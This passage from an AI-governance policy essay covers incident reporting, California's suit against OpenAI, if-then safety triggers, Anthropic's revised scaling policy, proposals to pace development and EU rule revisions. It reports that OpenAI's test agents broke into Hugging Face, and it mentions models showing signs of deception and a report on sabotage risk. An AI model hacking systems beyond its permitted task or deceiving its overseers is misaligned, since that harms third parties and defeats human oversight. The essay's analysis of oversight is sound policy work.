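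OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Arnold and Llerena suggest strengthening it by requiring developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, along with other events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. To keep this manageable, a company could send a brief notice first and the details after the emergency, and could report less urgent events periodically. The state would need the power to adjust the list of reportable events, because once officials understand a type of incident well, they learn less from further reports of it.

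### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The reporting law had not produced the information, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to compel OpenAI to provide it. His office opened an investigation and then subpoenaed the company, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

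California's complaint against OpenAI calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company obstructed the investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and did not disclose all the incidents it knew of.

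No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the case shows how hard it is to get evidence from an unwilling company, since even a subpoena produced little new information. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more, including records of what its staff knew in May, which METR's agreement with the company did not cover. But lawsuits are slow, and a judgment in two or three years would concern models that nobody uses anymore. The evidence would still help settle who is responsible for this attack, and might help legislators write a better reporting law.

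### Institutes and scientific panels

Evidence also has to reach people who can interpret it. An AI security institute can test a model itself instead of relying on a company's summary. Much of the best public evidence about whether models recognize when they are being tested comes from AISI in Britain, and no reporting law required it. But AISI and independent evaluators such as METR depend largely on companies' consent, and a company that dislikes the results can offer less access next time. The American institute survived the change of government that Casper and colleagues worried about in 2025, but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

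Scientific panels collect published research, judge how reliable it is, and explain it to governments that can't afford an institute. They do no testing themselves. Their main difficulty is speed. After OpenAI's o3 advanced beyond what the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had covered, Bengio's team published two short updates before the second edition, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. Such updates get findings to officials sooner, but they don't speed up the underlying research.

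The United Nations now has a panel too, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with experts from all five UN regions. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on July 1, 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a version of the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need scientific evidence, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This version is closer to Collingridge's dilemma than Bengio's is, because it leaves out the danger that early rules may be bad.

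The panel plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects, and its next annual report is due in time for a second meeting in May 2027. Its broad membership may help governments accept its conclusions, especially governments with no leading AI company of their own. But a panel that relies on published research can't assess what that research leaves out, such as an incident that a company hasn't disclosed.

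### Why reporting rules may produce little evidence

Developers still choose much of what they measure. Under SB 53, each large company defines the danger thresholds in its own framework, and the state can penalize it for breaking its own rules. A company that makes precise, demanding promises therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Minimum testing standards would help, and Arnold and Llerena warn that without them, a duty to share risk assessments can discourage a company from doing thorough ones.

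Lawyers' advice against writing down dangers is another obstacle. Casper and colleagues cite the 1981 case *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a precedent for it, and California's lawsuit could reinforce it, since AI developers' lawyers will have noticed how much the state wants the companies' internal messages. Casper and colleagues propose making the documents compulsory and letting outsiders examine them, so that a company with thin records looks careless. This should work for documents that every developer must produce, such as a risk assessment. It is less likely to work for an engineer's passing worry, which no regulator knows to ask for, so the state depends on whistleblowers to learn of it.

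Finally, a government has to be able to use what it receives. California's reports go to an agency whose main job is responding to emergencies, and only staff who need to know may see the summaries about internal use. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature or the federal government, but the provision does not mention those summaries. Arnold and Llerena consider such limits a mistake because unreleased models are the most likely source of news about national security. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank and protects details that would help attackers, but a warning is of little use if it stays with officials who can't judge it or act on it.

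California's first annual summary of incidents will be an early test of whether reporting rules produce useful evidence. If the break-in at Hugging Face did not count as an incident, the summary for 2026 may contain very little, and readers could wrongly conclude that the year was safe.

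## Setting triggers for stronger measures in advance

If officials wait for a report of a dangerous model before discussing how to respond, they may lose months, and by then millions of customers may be using the model. An if-then commitment avoids this delay. It is a promise or rule, fixed in advance, that a stated measure will follow if a stated capability or event appears.

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment. As Karnofsky (2024) states it, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place and delay the release if necessary. Companies put such promises in frontier safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous abilities they look for in their most capable models and what they will do if they find one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies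 have since adopted similar frameworks.

### How a trigger helps people who disagree about a risk

Suppose one legislator sees a 2 percent chance that AI will help beginners make biological weapons within five years, and another sees a 60 percent chance. They are unlikely to agree on restricting today's models. But both might accept a rule that developers must add strong safeguards if a careful trial finds that a model gives beginners real help in making such weapons. The first legislator expects the rule never to apply, so it seems to impose little burden. The second expects it to apply soon and wants it ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that people who disagree about whether a danger is imminent can still agree on what they would do if it arrived.

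The idea also appeals to both sides of the debate about evidence. Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted strong evidence before any highly committal policy, also asked for a blueprint that matches possible developments to policy responses. The news site Transformer points out that such a blueprint closely resembles an if-then commitment.

Some of the disagreement returns when the two legislators choose the threshold. The skeptic will want a high one, so that the rule doesn't cover harmless models, and the worried legislator will want a low one. Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer has to pay for some of them before anyone knows whether a model will reach the threshold. Even so, the legislators are now arguing about what a test result would mean, which is easier to settle than the probability of a catastrophe.

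### Building a trigger

The biological harm to prevent is that someone with little training makes and releases a weapon that kills many people. The trigger must come before that happens, so it could be a sign that a model makes beginners much more successful at the laboratory skills needed to make such a weapon. Suppose legislators set the threshold at a doubling of the chance of success on a typical task, compared with using the internet alone.

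The test would be a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran in 2025. Their estimate was about 1.4, with a plausible range that reached 2.62. If a developer has to act only when a trial has demonstrated a doubling, it would not have to do anything after this result. If it has to act unless a trial has ruled out a doubling, it would need safeguards, because the range extends above 2. A rule that mentions only "a doubling" lets whoever reads the results decide which of these standards applies.

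Newer models will be available by the time such a trial produces results, so legislators could leave a margin for error by setting the threshold at 1.5 instead of 2. They could also use a quick written test as a first alarm, so that a high score obliges the developer to start a trial and prepare the safeguards at the same time. Margins are hard to calculate, though. Anthropic's first framework called for tests with a sixfold buffer in scale, to give warning before a larger model became dangerous. The company admitted in 2024 that it could not predict such buffers with confidence.

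The measure has to match the harm. Here the developer could add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, with exceptions for approved scientists, and could better protect the model's weights against theft. The developer would also have to keep the weights private, since anyone with a copy could remove the filters.

Finally, someone has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and a developer that will lose money by saying yes shouldn't decide alone. A government institute could approve the design of the trial and see the raw results. The rule should also specify what happens if the institute misses its deadline. If the safeguards lapse at that point, a developer can gain by prolonging the dispute.

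Some signs are easier to measure than this one. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that experts noted the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power. An official could set a trigger at a particular estimated cost of the attack, well above what a foreign government could afford, because researchers often find ways to reduce the cost of attacks. Cryptographers could disagree about the estimate, but they would all be estimating the same quantity. If the estimate fell below the trigger, access to the results would narrow and agencies would start replacing the affected encryption.

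### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic put a trigger into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's earlier models had all been at ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3, which it applied to Opus 4, added filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and security meant to keep sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

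Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's framework required these safeguards if a model reached the threshold, and also if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, but it could for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time under ASL-2.

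This standard demands a lot of the developer, which has to find evidence of safety and act if doubt remains, but the measure was fairly mild. Customers still got the model, and Anthropic could have removed the filters if later evidence had been reassuring. The laboratory trial that began a few weeks later found no clear benefit to beginners from that summer's models, so the safeguards may have been unnecessary at first, but they were already in place when better models arrived.

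The measure was ready because Anthropic had started early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need ASL-3, and expected one of the next models to be close to the threshold.

Other developers also added biological safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out the danger. But developers have not always treated doubt this way. Reflection took a small trial with an outlier as a sign that its Beam model gave no material help. Anthropic itself handled doubt differently in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The company published a separate report on the risk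 that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models of this strength, but did not declare that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Why triggers fail

When Anthropic announced a complete rewrite of its framework on February 24, 2026, it said that one of several difficulties was that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company could still add its own safeguards as a precaution, but its doubts gave other companies and governments little reason to do the same.

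Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial as a better test, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Quick tests can also mislead if a company does them badly. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. In the same review, it reported finishing one round of tests three days late, which did no harm. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

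A more serious problem arises when the promised measure doesn't exist. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. It then found that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards it planned, such as a RAND security standard meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. RAND considers this standard "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. If a trigger requires a safeguard that nobody can build, the developer has to stop work, break its promise or revise the promise.

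The prospect of a pause can also bias a developer's judgment about whether its model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old framework gave it a reason not to admit that a model had done so, since this would lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. An outside decision-maker would reduce this temptation, but at the time Anthropic made these judgments itself.

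### How Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company no longer makes that promise. It keeps a public log of its changes, and the main ones are easy to follow:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if it can't put the required safeguards in place. It may relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". |
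| 2.0, October 2024 | It may also lower its safeguards if a rival reaches, or is about to reach, a threshold without equivalent ones. |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause disappears. Protection against theft by governments becomes a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic adds regular reports on risk and public safety goals. |
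| 3.1, April 2026 | It states more clearly that it remains free to pause. |
| 3.3, May 2026 | It revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It still says it can't commit alone to all its recommendations for the industry. |

Two of these changes came just before a commitment took effect. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet it. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been, since the earlier version had already excluded some insiders working for governments. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from that month, was more critical. Whatever the revision's practical effect, a requirement puts little pressure on a company that can change it a week before the deadline.

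The February 2026 change mattered more. On February 10, Anthropic admitted it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's work. The company had promised to set out the risks from misaligned models, and show how it had reduced them to an acceptable level, if a model crossed that threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped both the threshold and the promise. The new threshold was a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts this threshold as met if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, or could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Both would happen much later than the automation of an entry-level researcher's work.

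Anthropic's reason for the rewrite was that one careful company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused and others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise its promises, and had warned in the text that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the promises were binding.

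Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it won't follow. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. Their argument is reasonable, but it implies that the old promise to pause was never very reliable.

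A trigger can also lose its force while its wording stays the same. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments that someone might have written in 2020. Signs that a model was deceiving people would have been an obvious reason to stop, yet models have since shown such signs and development has continued. People may have got used to a danger they once took seriously, or the early signs may have been less alarming in weak models than people had imagined. A developer that wants to continue will naturally prefer the second explanation, so it helps to write down the reason for a threshold as well as the number.

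Anthropic's record suggests that a company will keep a promise if doing so alone doesn't hurt its business too much. For example, Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. Stopping while rivals continue would hurt a company far more. Version 3.4 concludes that outside bodies covering all the leading developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations. A law could cover all of those developers, but legislators would have to set the thresholds themselves. SB 53 leaves them to each company.

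### Proposals to slow development

Triggers work badly if models improve faster than anyone can test them. One response is to slow development until the evidence catches up. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories.

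The letter called for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, rather than for an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Such preparations address the problem Anthropic had with its higher safety levels, since a government that may need to slow AI in an emergency should learn how to do so beforehand. OpenAI paused its own model training after the break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause.

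In September, Dario Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. By 2026 models were strong enough for this, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

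In a second essay, published on November 30, he proposed a waiting period. A developer that produces a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule is an if-then commitment with an unusually simple measure, and doesn't require anyone to prove that the model is dangerous. But someone would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

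Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and delayed the main stage of training for its next model by six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. The day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

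### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that make small custom models can't. This objection is stronger against compulsory audits than against the waiting period, which would apply only to the most capable new models. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from both, but VandeHei and Allen note that people can download and alter some smaller models until few safeguards are left.

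Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect its position would probably ask for the opposite. Legislators still have good reason to check the details with people who don't work for Anthropic.

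Sacks has also asked why the companies need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. A company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it waited 14 days. But a company that waits longer may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

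An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China in other ways, such as restricting exports of advanced chips. Whether this is enough depends on how long the safety work will take. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming slowly if China refused. If Amodei's estimate of a year or two is right, a national rule might provide much of the time needed. Nobody has good evidence for either estimate, and Gan's calculations show how much depends on the productivity of safety research.

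The waiting period would gain less time than Amodei wants. Lifland estimates that if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days in the model, because research continues in the meantime. These are median results from a very uncertain model, but even the longest delay is well short of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly.

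Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation objects that holding back more capable AI could also hold back safety, because such AI could help researchers find security flaws, test safeguards and understand how models work. This is a good argument against a general halt but a weaker one against the waiting period, when a developer could still use the new model for safety research. Anthropic's experiment bars only research meant to make future models more capable.

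How much researchers could learn in 60 to 90 days depends on the question. METR published its account of the agents' behavior about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so a serious outside investigation can be done in that time. A laboratory trial like the one in 2025 takes far longer. For slower questions, such as the biological one, the trial would have to start on an earlier model, with safeguards in place until the results arrive. A waiting period would achieve little if the developer spent it preparing to move faster afterwards. Legislators could therefore list the work that has to be complete before the wait ends, such as outside tests of the model and a review of how the company monitors it, and the agency could extend the wait if the developer had not finished.

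## Making early rules easy to revise

A government agency could extend Amodei's waiting period. Most early AI rules need to be similarly adjustable, because legislators write them before they know much about the danger. In the school example, being able to recover part of the rule's cost was enough to make acting early the cheaper choice. But that recovery depends on someone discovering the mistake and on someone with the power to correct it being willing to do so.

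### Sunset clauses, reviews, delegation and sandboxes

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents can then end the rule just by blocking the renewal vote that its supporters need to win. A sunset clause suits a reporting duty that a state could do without for a few months. It would be reckless to attach one to a rule that keeps dangerous biological models off the market, because the rule could lapse while legislators were busy with other matters.

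The American record suggests that sunset clauses force legislators to decide but don't give them better information. When Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after September 11, 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 permanent. It kept renewing the other two until 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a bill and the provisions lapsed. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states adopted broader laws that would close government agencies unless legislators voted to keep them. Richard Kearney found in the survey *Sunset* (1990) that about a third of these states had since repealed or suspended the laws. The reviews took a lot of time and money and seldom led to the closing of an important agency. A sunset clause for an AI rule would probably work better if the same law paid someone to measure the rule's effects from the first day.

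A review clause requires someone to reconsider the rule on a schedule, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. California's SB 53, for example, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. Xavier's untested proposal is to review controls on AI in government every three or six months and to require those reviews to examine incidents, near misses and new models. An agency could revise its own guidance that often, but few legislatures could amend a statute twice a year.

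Legislators can also delegate technical details to a regulator, which is faster but gives elected politicians less control. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change certain details itself, but a change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months or withdraw the power altogether. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and, unlike a law with a sunset clause, renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

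A sandbox lets companies try new products under a regulator's supervision and relaxed rules. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Act's version. Authorities advise the companies and can suspend a trial that seriously threatens health, safety or rights. Companies that follow the agreed plan are safe from fines. Legislators have to choose how much protection to relax in exchange for learning how a product behaves.

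### What the British financial sandbox achieved

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016 and admitted companies in successive groups. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used this staggered entry to compare companies that had joined with those that had not. After joining, companies raised about 15 percent more capital and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any at all. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

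However, the FCA selected the participants, accepting only 50 of the 146 applications for the first two groups. Comparing companies over time corrects for part of this selection effect. But investors may also have treated admission as a sign of quality, in which case a much larger sandbox would help each company less. More importantly for AI policy, the study measured how the companies did, but not whether their customers were safer or whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it had seen.

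Sandboxes are most promising for products whose failures are small and visible, such as software that sorts job applications. They are less promising for the most capable models. A regulator watching OpenAI's test in July might not have stopped the agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

European regulators have had little time to learn from their own sandboxes. The AI Act required every member country to have one by August 2026, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the deadline is now August 2027. Spain started early, but the other countries may get their results only after companies have adapted to the main rules.

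### How the European Union revised its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, with a few uses prohibited and strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because the same model can be used to screen job applicants and to write poems.

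National governments were already discussing general-purpose systems when ChatGPT appeared, but its success made the gap in the proposed law much harder to ignore. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service still updates, recounts that the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models. The law entered into force on August 1, 2024, more than three years after it was proposed. New evidence drove this correction, which was fairly easy to make because the text could still be amended and no company had yet spent money complying with it.

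The next correction was about deadlines. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and companies were supposed to meet them by following technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules.

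In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but on November 19 it proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament backed its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Support had fallen to 423 votes by the final vote in June, with 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amended law took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline and about eight months after the proposal.

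The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official name, delays the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it delays them from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which would have raised costs too much to justify the original date.

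Officials had learned mainly about their own readiness. Nobody had found that hiring software was safer than the Commission believed in 2021. Politics also mattered. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes reflect a growing debate about how to balance innovation and competitiveness with protecting the public. Late standards gave the companies a good argument, but it might have been less successful if European leaders hadn't been so worried about falling behind the United States and China.

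Critics disagree about what the delay corrected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU only postponed the requirements. For people who support the requirements, the delay means 16 more months without them. It also postpones evidence about which side is right, since nobody can observe how well the requirements work until companies have to meet them. The extra time will be useful if the standards arrive, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

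The delay will also have some lasting effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling an AI hiring tool in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Under the old deadline, it would have had to comply before the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

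The Omnibus also tightened the law in one respect, and evidence of harm played a much larger part in that change. Software that makes people in photographs appear naked had become widespread since the AI Act passed, and the European Union cites this as a reason for a new prohibition. The prohibition covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers of other image software have to take reasonable precautions against such use. The Parliament included a ban in its position of March 26, 2026, and the prohibition applied from December 2. The AI Act had no emergency procedure for this, so the ban depended on a package of amendments that was already going through the legislature.

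### The training-compute thresholds

The Commission can change the AI Act's training threshold without a new law. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it gives the model's developer extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations, for reporting to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the same number into SB 53 eight months later.

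Legislators based thresholds on computing power mostly because they could measure it. They wanted to regulate dangerous abilities, but tests of those abilities were unreliable, and developers could run them only after training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls computing power a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk that is objective and lets regulators step in early. A high threshold also spares small companies. The European Commission estimated that training a model with more than 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros, and said the threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models.

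A fixed compute threshold won't single out the leading models for long. The computing power used to train them has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and two were above the American threshold of 10^26. Extrapolating from past trends, it forecast that 103 to 306 models would be above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one. The European rules would then cover many models well behind the leaders.

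Capable models can also stay below the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. They can also make up for less training by letting a model reason for longer when it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, that uses 10,000 times the usual computing power per answer. It would perform like a model trained with 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the law probably cannot count this extra computing power, because the text refers to what developers use for training.

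*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or building on parts of existing ones. California partly anticipated this by counting fine-tuning toward the total, but its threshold leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first selection of models that deserve a closer look. This seems right, and the European threshold works this way to some extent. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is harmless.

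Researchers have proposed several ways to improve the rule. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from extra computing power when they answer. A study for the Commission's research center, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes also considering how widely people use a model. Ansari examines 20 controls on the use of models, such as monitoring by cloud companies, and finds that 15 have technical components in commercial use today. But these controls work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against a capable government running a model for its own purposes.

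Governments and experts have pressed the Commission to update the threshold since at least July 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In October, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposed regular reviews by regulators and experts. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

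The Commission may have had a good reason to hesitate. In April 2025, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have released all but about two of the 30 models from the presumption, just as smaller models were becoming more capable by using more computing power when they run. Lowering it would cover more of those smaller models but also many harmless ones. So people who agree that the threshold is out of date disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The law requires the Commission to keep up with technology but gives no formula for doing so.

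European legislators changed the high-risk deadlines in eight months through a full legislative procedure, while the Commission went 14 months without changing a threshold that it could have revised by itself. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that an easy procedure is not enough to get a rule revised. Unlike the threshold, the deadlines had a fixed date that everyone could see coming and would have cost companies money if left unchanged.

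### Investment and lobbying

Companies often object that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. A business that prepared for the high-risk requirements by August 2026 spent money earlier than it needed to, while a less diligent competitor got another 16 months. Next time, more companies may wait to see whether the deadline holds. The British sandbox study indirectly gives the objection some support, because it attributes part of the extra funding to reduced regulatory costs and uncertainty.

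The Omnibus involved a choice between flexibility and predictability. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk requirements some months after the standards were ready, with a final deadline by which they would start regardless. Companies would not have had to comply before they had the standards to guide them, but nobody would have known exactly when the requirements would begin. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Parliament introduced fixed dates to ensure predictability and legal certainty. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to delay the requirements again or enforce them without the standards.

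A rule can change without surprising anyone if the process of changing it is predictable. Legislators can announce when they will review a threshold, what evidence they will consider, and how much notice companies will get. A developer needs to know whether the rules will cover a model before spending a year training it, but doesn't need to know that the threshold will still be 10^25 in 2029. Protecting existing products from every change would give companies more certainty, but it would create exemptions like the one for old hiring software.

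Revising a rule also gives lobbyists a chance to influence it. French and German officials had national companies in mind when they asked for a higher threshold, and AI developers have more money to spend on each review than the people their products might harm. But lobbyists target permanent rules too, and companies got the high-risk requirements postponed even though they had no sunset clause. Delegation may only move the lobbying from a parliament, where reporters can watch it, to an agency's meeting rooms. Publishing who asked for a change and what evidence they offered would help. Reviewers should also consider tightening a rule whenever they consider relaxing it.

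### Rules that stay because people have adapted to them

Bengio and colleagues warned that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. An ineffective rule can last much longer if it is cheap to comply with, because it lacks the opponents who would look for faults in an expensive one. Compliance staff know how to satisfy it, consultants sell advice about it, and officials can point to the reports they collect. If the rule's threshold is badly placed, the companies below it have no reason to complain, and the public may not know that those companies exist.

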